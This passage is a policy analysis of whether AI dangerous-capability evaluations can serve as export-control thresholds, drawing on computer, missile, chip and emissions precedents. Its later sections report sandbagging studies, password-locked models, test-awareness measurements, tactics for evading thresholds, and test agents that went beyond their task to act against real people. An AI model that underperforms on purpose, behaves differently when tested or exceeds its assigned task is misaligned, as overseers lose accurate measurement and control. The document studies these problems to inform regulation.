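Clustering was a bigger problem. A buyer could connect many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, and have them share a calculation. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters from readily available parts rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set 15 months later. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". An Indian research centre that Commerce had named as a proliferation risk was advertising its own clustered design.

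Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. A licence requirement for large single machines therefore still caused a foreign weapons programme some delay and extra work, but GAO concluded that the export control system was ineffective.

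The measure had also become unreliable. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between components. In 1997, a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that the real performance of delivered systems differed by a factor of two from what their ratings implied. Two machines equally useful to a weapons designer could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit. An advisory committee examined three replacement measures, but GAO found that none would have dealt with clusters.

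In 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, a length scientific work often needs. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (designed to do the same calculation on many numbers at once) or by 0.3 if it is not, then adds up the results. The first threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A non-vector processor capable of 10 billion operations per second counted for 0.003 trillion, so a machine could contain 250 of them without exceeding the limit.

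The weighting better identified machines useful for science, but a buyer could still connect several uncontrolled machines after delivery. BIS has since had to raise this threshold too. When BIS later set limits for AI chips, manufacturers designed products to fall just below them.

### Missile range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles and drones, which each country applies through its own laws. The most heavily restricted items, Category I, include complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A country's first nuclear warhead might weigh roughly 500 kg. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describes a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of Category I systems.

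Chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter. In January 1993, the members added complete systems with a range of at least 300 km regardless of payload, according to the Federal Register (2007). These went into Category II, for which officials decide case by case. The members had noticed that the first threshold covered missiles suited to one kind of weapon but missed those suited to others. The US classified AI benchmark has a similar gap because it leaves out biology.

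A missile will fly farther on the same engine and fuel if its owner replaces a heavy warhead with a lighter one. An exporter could understate the missile's range by describing it only with its heaviest warhead. MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, part of a handbook for licensing officers, therefore instructs them to consider the ability to trade payload for range. It warns that a missile's "inherent capability" may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications or the owner's intended use.

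The trade-off between payload and range can be large, as a simplified example shows. A rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its mass when the fuel has run out. Suppose a missile has 3,000 kg of fuel, 2,100 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With a 1,000 kg warhead, it starts at 6,100 kg, ends at 3,100 kg and reaches about 1,560 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn, its maximum range is the final speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity, or about 247 km. Halving the warhead to 500 kg raises the final speed to about 1,765 metres per second and the range to about 317 km.

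The seller could truthfully say this missile has a range of 247 km, and might never have flown it farther. Under the MTCR it is still a Category I system, because it could carry a 500 kg payload more than 300 km. The licensing officer can calculate this from the masses and the engine, without a test flight. South Africa has put the same principle into national law, and the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) retains the clause on trading range against payload.

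In the 1990s, American officials also controlled the export of programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" into which a user could plug some. The National Research Council explains that officials regarded the socket as a latent capability. The regulations did not mention such programs, and companies disliked having to learn of the practice informally.

These are the closest precedents for judging an AI model by what a determined user could get from it with better tools or further training, instead of by what its developer has observed. A regulator could cite them in reply to a developer who said its model had never carried out an attack in testing. The missile rule works well partly because physics limits how far a lighter load can extend the range. But according to the handbook, the inherent capability of an unmanned aircraft can be harder to determine than that of a ballistic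 missile.

Drones have also made the missile thresholds look dated. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argues that many modern drones meet the Category I definition without posing the nuclear threat that the MTCR was meant to prevent, and calls the regime "gravely out of date" for them. A slow surveillance drone, for example, may carry enough and fly far enough to qualify but be easy to shoot down. In 2020, the United States left the range and payload thresholds unchanged but decided to treat drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour as Category II. Unlike the computer thresholds, which went out of date as machines got faster, the missile thresholds look dated because less threatening products now meet them.

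### Reading a design and running a test

These thresholds had faults, but different people could apply them and reach the same result. Engineers who read an encryption program's source code would agree on the length of its key. From a computer's specifications, they could calculate the same rating, even if they all thought it a poor guide to the machine's usefulness. They might disagree about a missile's range, but the disagreement would be over masses and engine performance that they could measure.

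An evaluation score is more like the time it takes to break an encryption key than the length of the key, because it depends partly on the tester's resources. Doligez needed eight days to find a 40-bit key, while Goldberg found another in three and a half hours because he had more computing power and better luck. Regulators in the 1990s based the rules on key length rather than breaking time, so an exporter's legal position did not change when someone with more computers broke a key faster.

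Nobody has found an equivalent of key length for a model's ability to hack or to help make a weapon, and training computation is only a rough guide to either. A rule based on an evaluation would have to rely on a tester's attempt to draw the ability out. An engineer can calculate how far a missile that flew 247 km with a heavy warhead would go with a light one, but a tester who sees a model complete 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks has no formula for what a more skilled tester would get from it. Two competent testers might therefore place the same weights on opposite sides of a 50 per cent threshold.

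## How accurately evaluations measure dangerous capability

Even if every tester worked in the same way, chance would put some models on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Suppose a model needs an export licence if it solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks drawn at random from a very large pool, with one attempt at each. The regulator wants to know what share of the whole pool the model would solve, and the score on 100 tasks only estimates that share.

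Suppose a model should need a licence if its true success rate is at least 50 per cent, and it is judged by whether it scores at least 50 per cent on a test of 100 tasks. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent will wrongly need a licence about 18 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 55 per cent will wrongly avoid one about 13 per cent of the time. (The second error is rarer because a score of exactly 50 per cent counts as reaching the threshold.) The standard error of the score, a measure of its typical random variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a true rate *p* and *n* tasks. Here it is about 5 percentage points, which is also how far each model's true rate is from the threshold. With 400 tasks it falls to 2.5 points, and both errors drop to roughly 2 per cent. If a model's true rate is exactly 50 per cent, the result is close to a coin toss however many tasks are used.

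A regulator might want to be 95 per cent confident that a model's true success rate is under 50 per cent. On 100 tasks, the model would have to score 41 or lower, because a model with a true rate of 50 per cent scores that low less than 5 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, a score of 59 or higher would justify 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 50 per cent. Scores from 42 to 58 would justify neither conclusion.

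These figures assume that tasks are independent, but real tasks come in families. If a model can exploit a certain type of flaw, it will probably solve every task that contains it, so five such tasks provide little more information than one. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 20 families of five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tasks provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the two errors rise to roughly 30 and 26 per cent. Writing 15 more tasks for each family would bring the total to 400 but the effective number only to 38, so testers would need to add new families instead.

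Repeating the same task is even less of a substitute for testing new ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy on all 12 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes out of 12 justify 95 per cent confidence that the model's true success rate against that network is at least 78 per cent, but they are much weaker evidence of its success rate against other networks.

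Benchmark designers often leave out margins of error. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27 per cent, the designers chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain, which breaks the assumption behind such margins that tasks are drawn at random.

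The choice of tasks can affect a model's score more than chance does. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware (38 per cent). It solved 63 per cent of the challenges in the Easy group, so a 50 per cent threshold would restrict the model only if the regulator used the Easy challenges alone instead of the full set. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the model did better on the Hard group (39 per cent) than on the Medium group (30 per cent). A regulator therefore could not safely rely on experts' labels to keep a test equally difficult from year to year.

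### Attempts, budgets and tools

A model that solves a task in 20 per cent of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). The 89 per cent figure is more relevant when the target lets an attacker try again unnoticed, and the 20 per cent figure when a first failure sets off an alarm that may prevent a second attempt. In practice attempts are rarely independent, because a model that makes a mistake about a system once is likely to repeat it, so the gain from repetition is usually smaller than the formula gives.

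A model's average success rate can be much lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. On Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If the law set the threshold at 75 per cent, the model would fall well below it on average success but well above it on scenarios solved at least once.

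Partial credit can have the same effect. AISI's corporate network simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Its score is 30 per cent if only complete attacks count and 69 per cent if every step counts.

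Testers also limit how much computation a model may use on each task, usually measured in tokens. AISI found that each doubling of this limit raised the success rate on its hacking tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points, though its samples were too small to establish the exact rates. If each doubling added five points, a model that scored 40 per cent with 2.5 million tokens per task would score 50 per cent with 10 million and about 67 per cent with 100 million. Where a licence requirement depends on the score, the tester's choice of limit could therefore determine whether the developer needs a licence.

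AISI uses the budgets in this example. It caps one set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each and allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledges that the lower cap understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of the six longest tasks under the cap, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated networks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and reports no point at which extra computation stopped helping.

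More computation does not always improve a model's score. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A regulator would therefore have to specify the computation budget especially carefully for a hacking test. The budget may matter less in a written biology test, where a model usually cannot tell whether its answer is right.

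If testers stop a model after a few dollars' worth of tokens, they measure what it can do for an attacker with almost no money. An attacker can afford to spend much more than that. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against Zero Energy cost $168, so ten such runs would cost less than $2,000.

Tools and later techniques also raise scores, often after the developer has published its results. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. He also said that testers are still measuring only the "bare bones fundamentals" of what models can do. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater has a reason to advertise his agents' results. But a foreign buyer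 with a copy of the weights would have far longer than four weeks to improve the model.

Testers sometimes have to give a model fewer tools than an attacker would. AISI had allowed models internet access during hacking tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026, it reported that agents in one evaluation had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The new controls were necessary, but a lower score under them might reflect the missing tools rather than a weaker model.

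A law could fix testers' budget and tools, as AISI did when it set a 2.5 million token cap to compare models over time. Different testers would then get similar scores, but the scores would understate what a determined user could achieve. If the law instead required testers to get the best performance they could from the model, the scores would be closer to the real danger but would depend on the testers' skill and money. The second approach is the better measure for exported weights, since the recipient can keep improving on the result for years. Each score would also need a date, because better techniques can push a model past the legal threshold without any change to its weights.

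### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly everything in it, a condition known as saturation. AISI's set of separate hacking tasks became saturated in spring 2026. The set had only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task the best models could complete.

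METR had a similar problem with software tasks. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Legal thresholds of 8 hours and 60 hours would both fall inside that interval.

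The human times are themselves uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examines what would happen if METR's human testers had been systematically faster or slower than typical experts. An error as large as the normal spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an export rule would need the horizon itself, which is less reliable, because it has to classify a particular model at a particular time.

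The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs little improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a government set its threshold in the 2-to-30-minute range, a slight improvement would carry models well past it.

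Testers have responded by making harder tests, but models soon solve these too. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range called Zero Energy. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

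Saturation matters less when the law sets a fixed threshold than when officials have to compare models. If the law restricted any model that could break into Zero Energy in at least half its runs, no one could seriously dispute the result for any of the three models, and it would be the same at a threshold of 20 or 80 per cent. Saturation becomes a problem when officials need to raise the threshold because foreign models have caught up, or to judge whether a foreign model is of comparable quality. Two models that both score 100 per cent could differ greatly in ability without the test showing it.

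Some abilities are hard to score at any level of difficulty. In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which assesses abilities relevant to AI research and describes them as getting harder to measure. Some of its tasks require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Other graders might have scored them higher, and a developer whose licence depended on such a grade would have good reason to question the choice of graders. Whether a model has retrieved a hidden string of text is much less open to dispute, so regulators may be tempted to base restrictions on abilities that are easy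 to score.

CAISI could provide another view of these problems if it were free to publish its evaluations.

### From test scores to real harm

A precise, repeatable score is still a poor basis for a legal finding if it measures the wrong thing. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many tried to measure something that has no agreed definition, such as "harmlessness". The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and specialist testers of dangerous capabilities may do better. But a statute that used the phrase "capable of materially assisting a cyberattack" would create the same problem, because that phrase has no agreed definition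 either.

Biology provides the clearest evidence of a gap between tests and reality, because researchers have run controlled trials both on computer-based problems and in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based biosecurity problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading language models. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes for each question.

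*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading language models without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

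The two trials used models of the same generation, but a regulator would conclude from the first that they gave novices substantial uplift and from the second that they gave no noticeable uplift. The laboratory result is closer to the harm that export controls would aim to prevent. In the chat transcripts, participants struggled to get accurate, specific help with assembling DNA, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

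But the trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial of this size would more likely than not have missed a true doubling of the completion rate, and detecting one reliably would have required roughly 250 people in each group. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied success by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

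Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. An export agency that waited for a laboratory trial would often get results for a model that few people still used.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. A test of the model alone may therefore overstate how much it would help a novice, while understating what a skilled team could do with better tools and more computation. Regulators should focus on the skilled team when an export rule is aimed at military intelligence agencies, and more on the novice when it is aimed at lone terrorists.

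The main doubt about hacking evaluations is whether their simulated networks resemble defended ones. When Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April, AISI noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The Zero Energy simulation removed part of this doubt. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many recommended defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

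Irregular, however, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that there were seven of these challenges, and warns readers not to confuse Irregular's evaluation with OpenAI's internal tests, which had recorded successes. The results are compatible because the targets differed. But AISI's test would support a legal finding that GPT-6 Astra "can defeat well-defended systems", while Irregular's would offer little support, so the law would have to define "well-defended".

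### Agreement between testers and evidence from real systems

The strongest evidence that evaluations are accurate is agreement between testers who use different tasks. AISI and Irregular both compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also broke into Zero Energy on all 11 completed runs, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that might bring restrictions, so agreement between OpenAI and a government tester is some evidence that the judgement is correct.

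Independent measurements of progress have also produced similar results. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's results for software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months. Both institutions measure difficulty by how long humans take to do a task, so they could share an error. AISI had also estimated 8 months as recently as November 2025, but its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

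Some tests avoid the gap between simulation and reality by using real targets. Irregular gives models current, off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws. In a widely used database system, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw and wrote an exploit that let it run its own code on the server. The exploit worked on several versions, including the latest. Anyone who had it and could reach such a server over a network could have used it, so the test demonstrated a dangerous capability directly. The model also took over a process in a common browser, but this result was less complete because Irregular had switched off the protective layer that normally isolates web content. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that layer.

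Government security officials have also acted on test results. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and Constantin reports that the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Such advice needs less certainty than a licence requirement, because a company that follows it unnecessarily loses some money but still ends up with better defences.

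Outsiders cannot repeat the US classified benchmark's tests, so agreement between testers cannot provide confidence in its results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch errors. If the benchmark contained large families of similar tasks, or the agency's testers stopped models too early, outsiders could not find out.

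### Ruling a capability in or out

One verified success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Once GPT-6 Astra had produced a working exploit for the database, testers needed no further statistics to show that it could. A legal finding that a model "has carried out" a specified attack is therefore easier to support than a finding that it succeeds half the time. The government would have to choose the attack carefully, because weak models can carry out simple ones, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the exploit from Amazon's report.

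A model's failure at a task proves much less than its success, even if neither the developer nor the model has deliberately lowered the score. If a model fails all ten of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred straight failures lower that upper limit to 3 per cent, but only for the tools and budget that the tester used.

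Mythos Preview's results on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, show that a failed evaluation can be misleading. The model could not complete the simulation in its first evaluation, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. A newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, then completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. If an export agency had cleared "Mythos Preview" after the first result, the clearance would also have covered this more capable checkpoint.

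Developers have dealt with this uncertainty by taking precautions when they cannot rule a capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices had found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, only that it could no longer clearly rule this out.

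If there is even a 10 per cent chance that a model could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, a company has a sensible reason to add safeguards, since better filters are probably worth their cost. But that chance does not justify a finding that the model has the capability, because at those odds it probably does not.

On the 100-task test, a government could restrict every model that scores 50 or more. As a precaution, it could instead restrict any model whose score fails to rule out a true rate of 50 per cent, which means 42 or more. Or it could restrict only models whose scores are high enough to show a true rate above 50 per cent, which means 59 or more. The table shows how much this choice matters by giving the chance that each rule would restrict a model, assuming the tasks are independent.

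| True rate | Restrict at 50 or more | Restrict unless ruled out (42 or more) | Restrict only if proved (59 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | under 1% | 9% | under 1% |
| 45% | 18% | 76% | under 1% |
| 55% | 87% | over 99% | 24% |
| 65% | over 99% | over 99% | 91% |

The precautionary rule restricts almost every model above the threshold, but also three-quarters of those with a true rate of 45 per cent. The rule that requires proof restricts almost no models below the threshold, but misses three-quarters of those with a true rate of 55 per cent. The government has to choose between these mistakes, neither of which is a measurement error. A court reviewing its decision might want a different level of confidence from the 95 per cent assumed here.

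A "cannot rule out" finding can also result from a weak test. On a 20-task test, a model would have to solve five or fewer tasks for evaluators to be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate was under half. A model with a true rate of 35 per cent would receive a "cannot rule out" finding about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent on the 100-task test, even though its weights would be equally dangerous in both cases. The precautionary rule does at least encourage developers to run larger tests, whereas a rule that required proof of dangerous capability would encourage smaller ones.

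If a score falls in the uncertain range, an official can also order more testing before making a finding. With 400 independent tasks, that range narrows to roughly 46 to 54 per cent. A model that scored 45 per cent on the first 100 tasks and kept up that rate would then be clearly below the threshold, at least with the tools and budget used in the test.

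## How developers and models can score below a threshold

More testing will settle a borderline result only if the score reflects what the model can do. A licence requirement gives a developer a commercial reason to want a low score, and some models can deliberately do badly on a test. No published export rule yet depends on an evaluation, so nobody has seen an AI developer try to get around such a rule. But companies have designed products to stay within other numerical limits, and Nvidia is the clearest example in export control.

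### Chips built to fit the limit

The US chip rule of October 2022 restricted exports to China of chips that had at least 4,800 units of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. By early November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, according to Euronews (2022). Nvidia adapted its newer H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800.

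Nvidia broke no law, and it told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". But the A800 could calculate as fast as the A100, and its slower data exchange only added some time when many chips worked together. CSET reports that BIS came to believe such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

BIS dropped the limit on data exchange in October 2023, and both chips exceeded the remaining limit of 4,800. The government told Nvidia on 23 October that the controls on the chips applied immediately, weeks before the rule's general start date, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By then, the A800 had been on sale for about a year.

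The agency also tried to stop customers from getting around the rule by buying a larger number of weaker chips. It added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by the area of its main circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip rated at 1,600 now needs a full licence if its density is at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A designer can avoid the density limits entirely by spreading the same performance over more than 500 square millimetres, but larger chips cost more to make. For some chips just below the full licence threshold, exporters must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Officials can therefore see which products companies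 are designing to fit the rule.

Nvidia had to make its product worse in one respect because the rule measured a physical property of what the customer received. An AI developer could lower an evaluation score without changing what the customer gets.

### What an AI developer could do

The easiest way to score below a threshold would be weak elicitation. A developer could give the model few attempts and little computing power, then truthfully report the low score. Testers already understate models' abilities by accident, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a developer had done it on purpose. Developers would probably do this to avoid needing a licence if the law let them choose the test method.

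A model can also score low by refusing to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with a warning line at 80 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, but when OpenAI counted every refused or partly withheld answer as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as highly capable in biology. If 80 per cent were a legal threshold, a developer would have good reason to argue for the lower figure. Exported weights would probably score somewhere between the two, because a recipient could train the refusals away but the model would likely still get some of those questions wrong.

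A developer could also get a lower score by submitting an early version of a model. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed an industrial simulation that an earlier one had failed, though no developer is known to have submitted an early version to avoid a rule. The law could tie each result to a fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Every later version would then need a new test or an explanation of why the old result still applied.

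With hosted access, testers may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Fable 5 passed a flagged request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Anthropic designed the handoff as a safeguard, but a developer that wanted a low score could use the same arrangement.

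Developers can also make a released model less useful on chosen subjects. The original system card for Fable 5 described measures that made the model less effective when users asked for help building advanced language models. Willison (2026) links to a commentary whose title warns users that they will "never know" if Fable stops helping them. Anthropic said the measures were meant to avoid speeding up AI development, and in its changelog two days later it called them the initial version. If a developer did the same to hacking or virology before an export test, the developer or a foreign customer could restore the skill afterwards, though this remains a prediction.

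Another predicted tactic is to split a system into models that each score below the threshold. Suppose an attack has two stages, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. One model succeeds at the first stage 90 per cent of the time and at the second 10 per cent, while another model has the opposite strengths. If the stages are independent, each model alone completes the attack 9 per cent of the time, but the two together complete it 81 per cent of the time. BIS faced a similar problem with chips and responded by adding up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board. An AI rule could likewise require testing of everything a developer sells as one system, but a customer could still buy two models separately and connect them.

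A developer could also avoid the rule by posting its weights for anyone to download, since the American exclusion for published software would then cover them. China's draft has a similar exemption. Many companies publish weights for commercial reasons, but none is known to have done so to avoid an export licence. Publishing is less tempting for a company that sells subscriptions, because it would be giving away its product, than for one that earns its money by renting out computers, or that trails its rivals and wants users. If a licence requirement led even one such company to publish a dangerous model, the model could spread further than it would have without the requirement.

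### The car that recognised its test

Volkswagen went further than Nvidia and built diesel cars that behaved differently when tested. Their software detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel movement, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. They reported the next year that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating in September 2015, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

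A stricter laboratory limit would not have caught these cars. From September 2017, the European Union added an on-road test for new models, with instruments attached to the exhaust. Because road conditions vary, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. Regulators accepted a less precise test because it was harder to cheat.

The closest AI equivalent to a road test is replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra continue them with simulated tools. Another model, asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, chose the simulation 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of runs.

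Replaying past tasks from OpenAI's staff would also not reveal whether a model could help make a pathogen, because staff presumably don't ask for that help. Road tests of car emissions don't have this limitation, because ordinary driving produces exhaust.

### Models told to do badly

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell sandbagging from a lack of ability.

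In an early demonstration, *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on general questions, and the models did so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the researchers had instructed the models to give wrong answers. The experiment therefore showed that a developer could use a prompt to get a low score, but not that a model would deliberately score low without being told to.

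Other researchers gave models a reason to underperform instead of an instruction. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a study that gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. An export rule with a 50 per cent threshold would create a similar situation. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and that the goals in its prompt strongly influenced such deception.

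*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI study that tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform on certain tests unless they received a password and leaving the other three able to perform normally. A second team had to identify the two. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It correctly identified one of the two, but wrongly flagged all three normal models.

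The evaluators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained each model on a single correct example of a task and checked whether its score jumped. This exposed one of the two sandbagging models, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other sandbagging model had underperformed only on hacking exercises. The team ran out of time to set up training for tasks that required tools, so it never tried its best method on those exercises.

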